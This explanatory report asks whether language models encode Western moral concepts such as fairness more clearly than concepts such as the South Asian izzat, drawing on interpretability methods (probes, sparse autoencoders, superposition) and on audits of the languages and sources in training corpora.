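# Whose moral concepts language models represent most clearly

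## The question and what "clearly represented" means

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from a very large collection of writing. Companies then train it further on examples and feedback to produce an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The original collection holds far more writing by and about some populations than others. Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023) argued in *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* that AI systems therefore reflect the values of the culture that supplies most of the text, which they took to be the English-speaking West.

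That argument concerns the text models produce. A further question is whether models also internally encode the moral concepts of well-documented populations more clearly than those of others. A moral concept is a category people use to judge conduct or character. If the encoding is uneven, telling a model to take another culture's point of view may not correct the imbalance, because the model would have only an unclear representation of that view.

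This report uses two concepts, fairness and *izzat*, as its example throughout. "Fairness" is an everyday English word. *Izzat*, which reached South Asian languages from Arabic through Persian and Urdu, means the standing of a person and a family in the eyes of others. It is usually translated as "honour", which *The role of honour in interpersonal, intrapersonal and intergroup processes* defines as most social scientists do: a person's worth in their own eyes and in the eyes of other people. *Cultural Mechanisms of Leprosy-Related Stigma* describes research in Far-Western Nepal, where the word is *ijjat*. The researchers asked what makes someone a "good, proper or complete person" and concluded that personal and family honour mattered most, for both men and women. But respondents mentioned *ijjat* by name only to a limited extent, and the researchers inferred its importance largely from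 what people said about marriage, family and personal qualities.

### The chain from text to answers

The hypothesis is a chain of four links:

1. Some populations produce much more text than others.
2. Their concepts therefore occur more often in the training data.
3. Models encode frequent concepts more clearly than rare ones.
4. Clearer encoding affects what models say.

Any of these can be false while the rest are true. Developers filter and reweight web text before training, so the amount of text on the web does not determine how much of it a model is trained on. The number of writers does not determine which concepts appear, either. Outsiders write about izzat, and a good deal of English-language health research on British South Asians discusses it, so the concept can be common in text that the people who hold it did not write. A concept can also be common in text that rarely names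 it, as *ijjat* is in the Nepali interviews. A search for "izzat" would also miss the Hindi, Urdu and Bengali spellings.

There is good evidence that frequency affects how models encode facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that models form simpler internal representations of a factual relation, such as the one from France to Paris, when its terms occur together more often. The study left out non-factual relations, partly because accurate counts are much harder to get for them. A moral concept, for example, usually has no pair of words to count. The result also doesn't automatically extend to every kind of concept. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compared when models acquire a set of named criteria with how often those names appear in the training text, and found no correlation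 across 1,270 fitted metrics. Models acquired some criteria far earlier than frequency would predict, and acquired others with common names, such as "active voice", late.

Evidence about a model's training data and its answers does not establish how clearly it represents a moral concept internally. If its answers resemble those of Western survey respondents, the model may encode fairness more clearly than izzat, or it may encode both equally well but have learned in later training to answer in terms of fairness. Only examining the model's internals can distinguish these explanations.

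### How text becomes internal activity

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model that recurs below, the list has 2,048 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel. At each layer an attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the vector for "bank" can take account of "river" nearby. A second module, the multilayer perceptron, transforms each position separately. Both add their results to what was already there:

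$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention update} + \text{perceptron update}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks the next token. A *representation* of a concept is the pattern in these vectors that carries information about that concept. *Readout* is the later processing that turns this information into words.

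A single entry in the vector $h$, called a "neuron", often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions instead. A concept has a *linear representation* if there is a direction $\phi$ in the space of vectors such that the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ pushes the model's output towards the concept. For relations, the equivalent is a linear map. Merullo and colleagues used one that takes the vector for "Miles Davis" and approximates the vector from which the model produces "trumpet".

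Researchers disagree about how many concepts work like this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that some features are approximately linear, from a strong one, that nearly all are. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak hypothesis and substantial evidence against the strong one. Directions can also differ between languages. A direction for honour that a researcher finds with English sentences may be a poor guide to how the model processes इज़्ज़त, the Hindi word for honour.

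A *linear probe* is a simple classifier for a concept the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher collects sentences that involve fairness and matched sentences that do not, runs them through the model, records the vector $h$ for each sentence at some layer, and fits weights $W$ and $b$ so that $Wh + b$ separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new sentences, the vectors contain the information in an easily accessible form, though the probe may have found something that merely accompanies fairness in those sentences. A common check is to train a second probe on the same data with random labels. If it does nearly as well, the first result is weak evidence about the concept.

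A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, many more than the vector has entries, and rebuilds each vector from a handful of them. In symbols, $h \approx Dz$, where $D$ is the dictionary and most of the numbers in $z$ are zero. The standard training objective is

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions at once. Each direction is called a *feature*. Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly, so a label such as "fairness" is an interpretation that needs testing.

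### Five measures of clarity

"Clearly represented" can mean at least five things.

One measure of clear representation is whether anyone can find a feature for the concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, distinguish three increasingly strong senses in which a sparse autoencoder may have learned a concept: detection, separation and approximation. When a search finds no feature, the cause may be the autoencoder rather than the model. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) points out that an autoencoder trained on general text can learn the frequent features and miss the rare ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), for example, purple plumage on a bird's underside appeared in too few photographs for the autoencoder to learn a feature for it. Barez and colleagues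 report that retraining an autoencoder from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features, and that the frequent, clear ones are the most likely to reappear. An autoencoder might therefore have a feature for fairness and none for izzat even if the model encoded both equally well.

Probe accuracy is the most common measure of how clearly a model represents a concept, but it is also the first to stop being informative. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on OLMo-2 1B with 240 pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Mean accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 of the model's training and barely changed over the next 32,000 steps. A classifier that saw only the words scored 86% on the same kind of material. A probe for izzat could likewise score very well by detecting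 the word itself.

Clear representation also depends on how well the model separates a concept from similar ones. A model could treat izzat as a synonym for reputation, or associate it with news reports of honour killings, and a probe trained only to tell izzat from neutral text would not reveal this. It helps to compare the directions of several probes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained separate probes for six moral categories. All six reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, on small test sets, so accuracy could not distinguish them. The average similarity between their directions was 0.26, against 0.013 for six non-moral concepts put through the same procedure. The moral directions are therefore distinct, but they share a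 component that the non-moral ones lack. That component may be emotional charge as much as morality, since the non-moral comparison did not control for emotion.

Another measure is how much noise a concept's representation survives. The researcher adds random noise to the model's vectors and finds the level at which a trained probe's accuracy falls below a threshold. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* uses 60%, where guessing gives 50%. A concept that the model encodes by a wide margin, or several times over, tolerates more noise. In one experiment, this measure showed a difference that accuracy did not. Reblitz-Richardson further trained three copies of an early version of OLMo-2 1B, one on fables, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin. Probe accuracy was 0.74 to 0.75 in all three. After correction for the overall size of the vectors,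 the copy trained on repeated statements tolerated a noise level of 1.37, and the other two 1.75 and 1.87. The gap is modest, and the confidence interval for the comparison with the fables only just excludes zero, but it suggests that repeating a bare moral claim many times may leave a more fragile representation than varied prose does, a difference that a word count would not show.

The measure that connects encoding to behaviour is whether changing a representation changes the model's output. Researchers delete a direction, strengthen it, or swap in its value from another sentence, then check whether the answer changes. For example, the causality score that Merullo and colleagues use counts how often an edit to the representation of Miles Davis makes the model name the guitar.

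The sharpest disagreement is between tests that read a concept from a model's activity and tests that change that activity to see how the output responds. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truth and falsehood in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, while the model was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activity into features and ranked the features twice, once by how closely each lined up with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to it. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Deleting 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random sets flipped 1%. Yet the probe-only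 features shifted the probe's reading far more than the shared ones did, so much of what the probe read had little effect on the model's answers.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some middle-layer activity in image models that count objects changed the count, although probes could recover little about the count from that activity. So izzat could affect the model's answers even if a probe for it scored low.

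The first four measures help show whether frequent concepts are encoded more clearly, and the intervention test helps show whether that encoding affects the model's output. If fairness and izzat were compared on probe accuracy alone, they could score the same despite a large difference in how clearly the model represents them.

### Having, attributing, stating and endorsing

Even a perfectly clear representation of a concept doesn't determine how the model uses it. A model *has* the concept of izzat if it can distinguish it from similar concepts. It *attributes* izzat if it can identify who holds the concept and how strongly, including how South Asians differ among themselves. It *states* the concept by bringing it up or explaining it when someone asks, and *endorses* it by using it as a standard in its own judgments.

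People can easily distinguish understanding a moral concept, knowing who holds it, and endorsing it. *Self-harm in British South Asian women* describes women for whom izzat was pervasive and internalised, but who also said that its burden fell unequally on them and that it kept others in the community from listening. They fully understood the concept, knew who held it, and could explain it to an interviewer, but there is no simple answer to whether they endorsed it.

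Tests of language models often fail to separate the four. When Benkler and colleagues told a model that it was a person of a given age, nationality and sex in an ethnographic interview, they tested attribution and statement at once, and a failure of either could produce a poor answer. What a model states also depends on how one asks. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that models can give different verdicts on the same moral scenario in different languages, so a concept that goes unmentioned in English may still appear in Hindi. A model can also state a principle without endorsing it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on "moral hypocrisy", a gap between the abstract principles models profess and their judgments of concrete cases.

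The remedies also differ. A model that lacks the concept of izzat needs better training text, while one that has the concept but never mentions it may only need a different prompt. Whether a model should endorse izzat is a choice about values, and a developer might well want a model that understands it thoroughly but declines to recommend revenge for an insult to the family.

### WEIRD, Moral Foundations Theory and the World Values Survey

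To say whose concepts a model encodes, researchers need some account of which populations hold which values. Most of this research relies on one label, one theory and one survey.

WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The acronym began as a criticism of psychology, which drew most of its research subjects from such societies and generalised to everyone. In work on AI, "WEIRD bias" means treating the values of these societies as universal human ones. As a yardstick, WEIRD divides the world in two and hides the differences within each part. Britain is a WEIRD country, yet more than 8.5% of its population is of South Asian origin, according to *‘We don’t talk about that around here’*, which describes *izzat* and *sharam* (shame) as core constructs in those communities. The division also does not track particular values reliably. In the survey data that Benkler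 and colleagues used, Japan was among the most secular of eight countries, while the typical American respondent fell on the traditional side.

Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped to develop, holds that moral judgment everywhere draws on a few innate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, a later addition, liberty. It groups care, fairness and liberty as protecting individuals, and the other three as binding people into groups. Researchers on language models like the theory because it gives them a short list of categories to probe for. The main objection is that this list includes fairness but not honour. Researchers using it can measure how clearly a model encodes fairness, but they have to look for izzat under loyalty, authority and sanctity. A rival theory, morality-as-cooperation, derives seven domains from evolutionary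 game theory. Results also depend on how the foundations are scored. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) scored the same model-generated characters on the foundations in two ways, with a questionnaire and from their cultural attributes, and the results differed substantially in both trend and scale.

The World Values Survey has collected answers to questions about values from people in more than 100 countries over some four decades, and studies of models often use it as the human standard. Political scientists summarise part of it as a scale from traditional to secular values, which Benkler and colleagues rebuilt from five questions on the importance of God, whether children should learn obedience or independence, abortion, national pride and respect for authority. The chief objection is that researchers using a fixed questionnaire must assume its questions mean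 the same thing everywhere, and learn nothing about what it leaves out. Someone in Lahore and someone in Warsaw could give identical answers to those five questions even though izzat governs much of the first person's life and plays no part in the second's. The survey can show that a model's opinions are closer to one country's average than to another's, but it was not designed to show which moral concepts people use to form their opinions.

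## Whose writing is in the training data

A population appears in a training corpus only if developers collect text that records its words or describes it. Most of that text comes from the public web. Conversation, private messages and undigitised print are missing, so people who publish online are better represented than people who don't. For example, the web has no record of an elder in Gujarat settling a family quarrel by appealing to izzat (honour), but it may have weekly columns by a London newspaper writer who disapproves of such appeals.

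### What Common Crawl collects

The usual starting point for training data is Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies part of the public web and gives the copies away. Its February 2026 crawl contains 2.1 billion pages from 45.5 million hosts, which are roughly websites (Common Crawl, 2026).

Common Crawl collects only a sample of the web. For some crawls, it reports starting from the homepages of the 60 million top-ranked hosts and domains and following links for at most six steps. It also adds two or three million addresses of pages in 130 less-represented languages. Even so, its crawler is more likely to miss a community whose sites attract few links.

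English is the most common language in Common Crawl, which runs a language detector on each page and counts the page's main language. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that in July 2026 English accounted for 40.6% of pages, Turkish for 1.3%, Persian for 0.70% and Arabic for 0.65%, although far more people speak Arabic than Persian. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), which counts websites rather than pages, puts English at 49.5% in August 2026. Neither figure measures the amount of text, and counting one language per website misses translations. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each.

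The differences are much larger in news. *Infini-News* (2026) tracks Common Crawl's separate news archive, where English, Spanish, Russian, German and Italian each add millions of articles a month. The small languages the paper plots add four to six orders of magnitude fewer, and in some months none.

Geography is harder to measure than language. Common Crawl sorts pages by the ending of the web address, such as .de for Germany. In 2026, European endings account for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9%, South American ones for 3.0% and African ones for 0.6%. But 45% of pages have addresses ending in .com or .net, which belong to no country. North American endings account for only 1.6% of pages, even though North Americans publish a lot. Some African and Asian publishers use .com too, so the figures for Africa and Asia are too low by an unknown amount.

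Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English" and has asked speakers of other languages to suggest websites. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) reports that 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 addresses by September 2025. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the effort is tiny compared with a crawl of two billion pages.

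### Pages per speaker

A language's share of pages is hard to interpret without knowing how many people speak it. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English makes up 42.1% of Common Crawl pages and 18.5% of the world's people speak it, while Arabic makes up 0.7% of pages and 4.1% of people speak it. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* reports that Gujarati, an Indian language, makes up 0.0127% of pages and has about 65.5 million native speakers. The Gujarati figures are the least reliable of the three because they come from an automatically generated report based on Common Crawl's statistics and Wikipedia.

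With a crawl of 2.1 billion pages and a world population of about 8.2 billion, the calculation for English is

$$\frac{0.421 \times 2.1\ \text{billion pages}}{0.185 \times 8.2\ \text{billion people}} \approx 0.58$$

or 58 pages for every 100 speakers. The same sum gives these results for the other two:

| Language | Share of pages | Speakers | Pages per 100 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 1.5 billion | 58 |
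| Arabic | 0.7% | 340 million | 4.4 |
| Gujarati | 0.0127% | 65.5 million | 0.4 |

English has about 13 times as many web pages per speaker as Arabic and about 140 times as many as Gujarati. German and Japanese have even more than English by the same figures, at over 90 pages per 100 speakers, because nearly all their speakers live in rich countries, while English has hundreds of millions of second-language speakers in poorer ones. So wealthy, connected populations are overrepresented on the web, as English is, and they include non-Western populations such as Japan's.

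The table also can't show how much Gujaratis write, because many of them write in English or Hindi and their pages count towards those languages. Some pages also have no human author. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that the share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text grew faster among English-only pages than among pages in other languages, at first by 3 percentage points a year and later by 6. Part of the recent growth in English text therefore comes from models rather than people.

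### What filters remove

Developers discard much of what Common Crawl collects. The best-documented examples are FineWeb, for English, and FineWeb-2, for other languages, both from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes the processing steps in detail. The researchers started with 96 crawls from 2013 to 2024, set aside the roughly 40% of documents classified as English, and processed the rest.

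A classifier first labels each document with a language and a confidence score. When the classifier has no label for a language, the document either drops out or ends up under another language. Earlier corpora used classifiers that covered 107 or 176 languages, and FineWeb-2 uses one that covers 1,880. The pipeline then drops documents below a confidence cutoff, which it sets for each language from the spread of scores:

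$$\text{cutoff} = \max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ \text{median} - \sigma\}\}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Cutoffs above 0.8 worked best for Arabic and Russian. For Swahili, the best cutoff was about 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the documents labeled as Swahili. Some of those were surely not Swahili, but a single strict cutoff for all languages, which some earlier corpora used, would have removed a larger share of Swahili text than of Russian text.

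Overcounting is just as serious. A small language is so rare on the web that a classifier's occasional mistakes with a large related language can outnumber the genuine documents. Native speakers checked 2,000 random documents that the classifier had labelled as Moroccan Arabic, and under 2% actually were. A further filter, for words common in one language and rare in others, raised the proportion only to 4%. For Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, the same filter raised it from 2% to 27%. The number of documents labelled as Moroccan Arabic is therefore almost useless for estimating how much Moroccans write in it.

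The next step, removing near-duplicates, treats English differently. For FineWeb, Hugging Face removed duplicates only within each crawl, so an English page that stayed online for years can appear many times. For FineWeb-2, it removed duplicates across all crawls, then let some of the documents that had duplicates count up to ten times in training. The two corpora together hold 30.9 billion documents, about 5 billion of them from FineWeb-2. English therefore makes up about 84% of the documents in the combined release, compared with about 40% of the input documents. The releases cover slightly different years and other filters play a part, but the difference in how duplicates were removed probably explains much of the rise.

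Quality filters then delete documents that look like spam, menus or gibberish. They use rules of thumb based on how often words repeat, average word length, and how many lines end in punctuation. Rules tuned to English work badly for other languages because, for example, German words are longer and Chinese words shorter. Penedo and colleagues therefore adapted the thresholds to each language, basing many of them on statistics from that language's Wikipedia. This helps speakers of other languages, but the filters may be more likely to delete text unlike an encyclopaedia, such as chat or transcribed speech.

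Penedo and colleagues chose among filters by training small models on nine languages and comparing their scores on tests of reading, knowledge and reasoning. This comparison shows which filters make models more capable, but not whose writing the filters removed. The tests also did not measure bias or diversity.

Filtering also affects social groups within a language. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) cites an audit by Dodge and colleagues as evidence that corpora built from crawled text are skewed by demographic group and by source. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), by Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, traces part of the problem to how developers define quality, because that definition can bring their own values into the data. A developer who treats edited prose as the standard for good text will favour people with the education to produce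 it.

FineWeb-2 contains very little text in most of its languages. Only 203 of its 1,868 combinations of language and script have at least 10,000 documents. In 1,320, or about 70%, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. For a study of moral concepts, this matters more than the raw counts, because Bible translations contain many moral words, such as the local words for sin, mercy and righteousness, but convey the morality of an ancient Near Eastern text. A model could learn a good deal of moral language from them but almost nothing about how the language's speakers judge one another.

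### What developers add and repeat

After filtering, developers decide how much of each source to use and what to add from outside the web. The few figures that companies have published show that English's share grows at this stage. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) collects these figures. English made up 92.65% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), 89.7% for Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and nearly 90% for Anthropic's Claude 2 (2023), about twice its share of Common Crawl pages. Newer models may use a quite different mix.

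The datasets that developers share also skew toward English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* finds that English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the volume on Hugging Face and 79.4% of all downloads. In November 2025, their share of downloads was lower, at 67.6%, and multilingual datasets that include English had gained share.

Archives and libraries could in principle correct the web's bias. Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens of openly licensed text, is the largest attempt. It barely overlaps with the web corpora. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) report in *Common Corpus* that fewer than 2% of the pages from FineWeb's top 1,000 domains also appear in it. But its cultural holdings come from institutions in the United States and the European Union, and much of the material is from the nineteenth century or earlier because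 copyright no longer applies to works that old. It has many French, German and Dutch books but only small amounts of Arabic, Bengali and Urdu.

Publishers are restricting access to their writing. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restrict crawling for 45% of C4, an older filtered version of Common Crawl. About 5% is fully blocked, disproportionately from the best-maintained sources. These restrictions shift the training data away from groups whose writing appears mainly in professional journalism and toward anyone eager to be copied.

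### Which English

English makes up so much of the training data that the kinds of English included matter more than how most other languages rank. Nayeem and Rafiei compared American and British English using 1,813 pairs of matched forms, such as "color" and "colour". They calculated the American form's share of each pair's occurrences in six pretraining corpora, including C4, Wikipedia and a collection of books.

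American forms were the majority in all six datasets. The American share of spellings ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in the books, and the American share of vocabulary ranged from 61% to 75%. A second method, which scores short phrases by how much more common they are in American or British books, gave American shares of 72% to 80%. The imbalance continues in post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. Across 21 public post-training datasets with 11.6 million samples, 76% of the matched forms were American, and the share reached 87% in the data on safety preferences.

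The method identifies which variety of English a text uses, not where its writer lives. Many Indians and Nigerians write "colour", so the British column includes text from much of the former empire, and many non-Americans write "color". Still, the results are consistent across corpora, which makes it hard to treat "English-speaking" as one population. If American writers use "fairness" differently from British or Indian writers, a model trained on these corpora will learn mostly from the American use.

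### State media

Governments are among those who want their writing in training data. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2 for pages from state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, funds or heavily influences. They matched outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database with independence ratings for each outlet, to web addresses and extracted every page from those addresses. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing duplicates across crawls. They classified the outlets as either controlled, such as Russia's RT, or independent, such as the BBC.

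State media's share of English pages fell from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of those state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%. The rise was steepest after mid-2024, when pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while those from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling. They applied the database's 2025 grades to every year, and by then it had reclassified the American government's broadcasters as controlled. With the 2022 grades, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

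In several smaller languages, state media make up much more of the text:

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

About one Uyghur page in ten comes from a government-controlled outlet, so a state that wants to shape opinion among or about Uyghurs may have chosen what those pages discuss. A high share of state media need not mean propaganda, however. Māori also has a high share, but all of it comes from outlets that the database classes as independent. In both languages, a few editors have a disproportionate influence on the text used to train models. Li and colleagues point out that Russian and Chinese state media are also plentiful, but they make up only 1.0% and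 0.2% of pages in those languages because there is so much other writing.

### Text by a group and text about it

The figures so far measure four different things: the language of a page, the country of the website, the author, and the people it mentions. Researchers often use one as a stand-in for another. Izzat shows how far apart they can be. None of the four pages below is exotic:

| Page | Language | Website's country | Author | Contains "izzat"? |
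|---|---|---|---|---|
| A London newspaper's report on an honour killing in Lahore | English | Britain | Probably an outsider | Perhaps, once, with a gloss |
| A British Pakistani woman's post about pressure from her relatives | English | Unknown (.com) | An insider | Perhaps not |
| A cricket report from the BBC's Urdu service | Urdu | Britain | An Urdu speaker | No |
| A page from an Urdu Bible | Urdu | Unknown (.org) | Translators | Perhaps, in Urdu script |

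A search for "Pakistani" near "honour" would find the first page and could miss the second, which contains more information about how izzat works in a family. Pages where insiders use the concept of fairness are easy to find. English speakers seldom explain fairness to one another, but they constantly invoke it in arguments about taxes, football and who does the washing-up. A model can learn from those arguments which cases count as unfair and what people think should follow.

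Most web text can't be reliably placed in a country from the available information. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt in *FineWeb-CLaR*, trying to assign a country to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 from its web address alone. They looked for a country ending, an explicit setting such as "en-GB", or a match in a table of 1.3 million known address patterns. They could place 25.6% of documents, and had high confidence in only 7.7%. In random samples from the high-confidence group, their label matched the region declared by the page in 41% of cases and the location of the server in 22%. The three measures capture different things, so disagreement isn't always an error, but none of them identifies an author.

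The largest group that Al Ghussin and colleagues could place was English from Britain, with 1.33 billion documents. Nayeem and Rafiei found mostly American spelling in every corpus they checked. British English probably ranks first here because British sites often end in .uk, while American ones mostly end in .com and remain unplaced. At the other extreme, Chichewa from Malawi has 546 documents. Small groups also depend on few publishers. In 34% of the combinations of language and country that Al Ghussin and colleagues examined closely, more than half of the documents came from a single domain. Where all of them did, the domain was typically a multilingual portal or a site that mass-produces machine translations, so the "local" text may have no local author.

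An early version of their analysis also shows the problem with using language as a proxy for place. To save effort, they used a sample of FineWeb that cut English about fiftyfold but kept other languages whole. The Caribbean then seemed to lack text on every cultural topic they looked for. The gap disappeared when they restored all the English. Much of the web text connected with the Caribbean is in English, so a developer who judged the region's coverage by its other languages would find almost none.

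English from different countries also covers different subjects. Al Ghussin and colleagues sorted documents into 14 cultural categories, including values, and compared the resulting profiles. The distance between the Indian and American English profiles was 0.071, compared with about 0.002 or less between most random halves of the same country's documents. This is good evidence that the subjects differ, but it doesn't reliably show how, because two human annotators agreed only weakly on which category a topic belonged to, and the automatic labels matched their consensus in 22% of cases.

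Nobody has yet measured how much text in a corpus comes from people who use a moral concept themselves and write about it in their own terms, which is the measurement that matters most for the hypothesis. Shares of text by language and country are rough substitutes. They show that Gujarati and Chichewa speakers contribute very little text in their own languages, but not how much of the corpora describes izzat as the people who live by it understand it.

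### The corpora nobody outside can inspect

All of these audits cover open corpora. The companies that build the leading commercial models do not publish theirs. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists more than a dozen organisations, including Meta, Google and Alibaba, that let anyone download the numerical weights that training produced for some of their models. Nobody can tell from the weights what mix of languages the training data contained, how it was filtered, or how many times the developer repeated each source. A few non-profit groups, such as the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models, also release training materials.

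For the leading models, outsiders therefore don't know the present share of English, how much licensed or private text the companies have bought, or how much of the data other models wrote. These unknowns could make the data either more or less English than the open corpora. A company might pay for Hindi newspapers and Arabic books that no crawler reaches, or it might filter for textbook-like English even more strictly than the developers of the open corpora do. Langlais and colleagues report that recent documented models were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, and English FineWeb alone holds over 15 trillion, so a developer working at that scale would find it hard to avoid the public web. The broad ranking of languages therefore probably carries over, with English far ahead of Gujarati. The exact proportions may not, so a researcher who compares a commercial model's answers with word counts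 from FineWeb or C4 may be using a corpus that the model was never trained on in that form.

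## How the frequency of a concept affects its internal representation

Gujarati and Chichewa speakers supply far less training text than English speakers. This affects how clearly models represent their concepts only if models represent rarer concepts worse. Experiments with very small networks give a reason to expect that they do, and the best evidence comes from a study of factual knowledge in real language models. It is much less certain that the same is true of moral concepts.

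### Why rare concepts get less space

A language model has more concepts to encode than its vectors have entries. If every concept needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, OLMo-2 1B could encode at most 2,048 concepts, because its vectors have 2,048 entries. Models encode more by letting directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, it also produces a faint false signal along every direction that overlaps with its own.

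Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade-off in networks small enough to draw. The input is a list $x$ of features, which here means properties that a piece of data may or may not have, rather than directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to rebuild it:

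$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature $i$. Its length is about 1 if the network represents the feature and 0 if the network ignores it. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the error

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is an importance that the researchers assign to each feature. Frequency enters through the first sum, which runs over the data. A network that ignores a feature makes an error only on examples where the feature is present, so the average cost of ignoring it is roughly

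$$I_i \; p_i \; \mathbb{E}[v_i^2]$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the feature is present and $v_i$ is its strength when it is. A feature that is ten times rarer is ten times cheaper to ignore.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five equally important features in two dimensions. When each feature was present in 5% of examples, the directions representing the features formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature at full strength produces a false reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31, for each of its two neighbours. The two features on the far side get a reading of −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero.

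The researchers then made only one of the five features rarer, and its neighbours moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, and so present in roughly 2% of examples, the best solution changed from the pentagon to one that placed the four common features in two pairs of opposite directions and left out the rare one. By the formula above, leaving out a feature adds about 0.017 to the error if the feature is present in 5% of examples, but about 0.007 if it is present in 2%. At 2%, leaving out the rare feature added less error than the interference from including it.

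Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. In the pentagon, all five features get 0.4 of a dimension each. After the change, the four common features get 0.5 each and the rare one gets 0.

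A feature's rarity matters here only relative to that of the other features. When all features are rare, two of them are seldom present at once, so they seldom interfere, and the network can represent more of them. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the network represented two features when all were always present, four when each was absent 80% of the time, and all five when each was absent 90% of the time. The figure of 2.5 applies only to this tiny network, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

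Importance can also make up for rarity. Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of one extra feature from a tenth to ten times that of the feature it competed with for space. Depending on its importance and on how sparse the features were, the network left it out, stored it in superposition, or represented it in its own dimension. In a language model, the nearest equivalent of importance is how much a concept helps to predict the surrounding text. Izzat is rare in English, but in a story about a broken engagement in Lahore it may predict much of what the characters do next. Such a concept could take up more of the model's representational space than its frequency alone would suggest.

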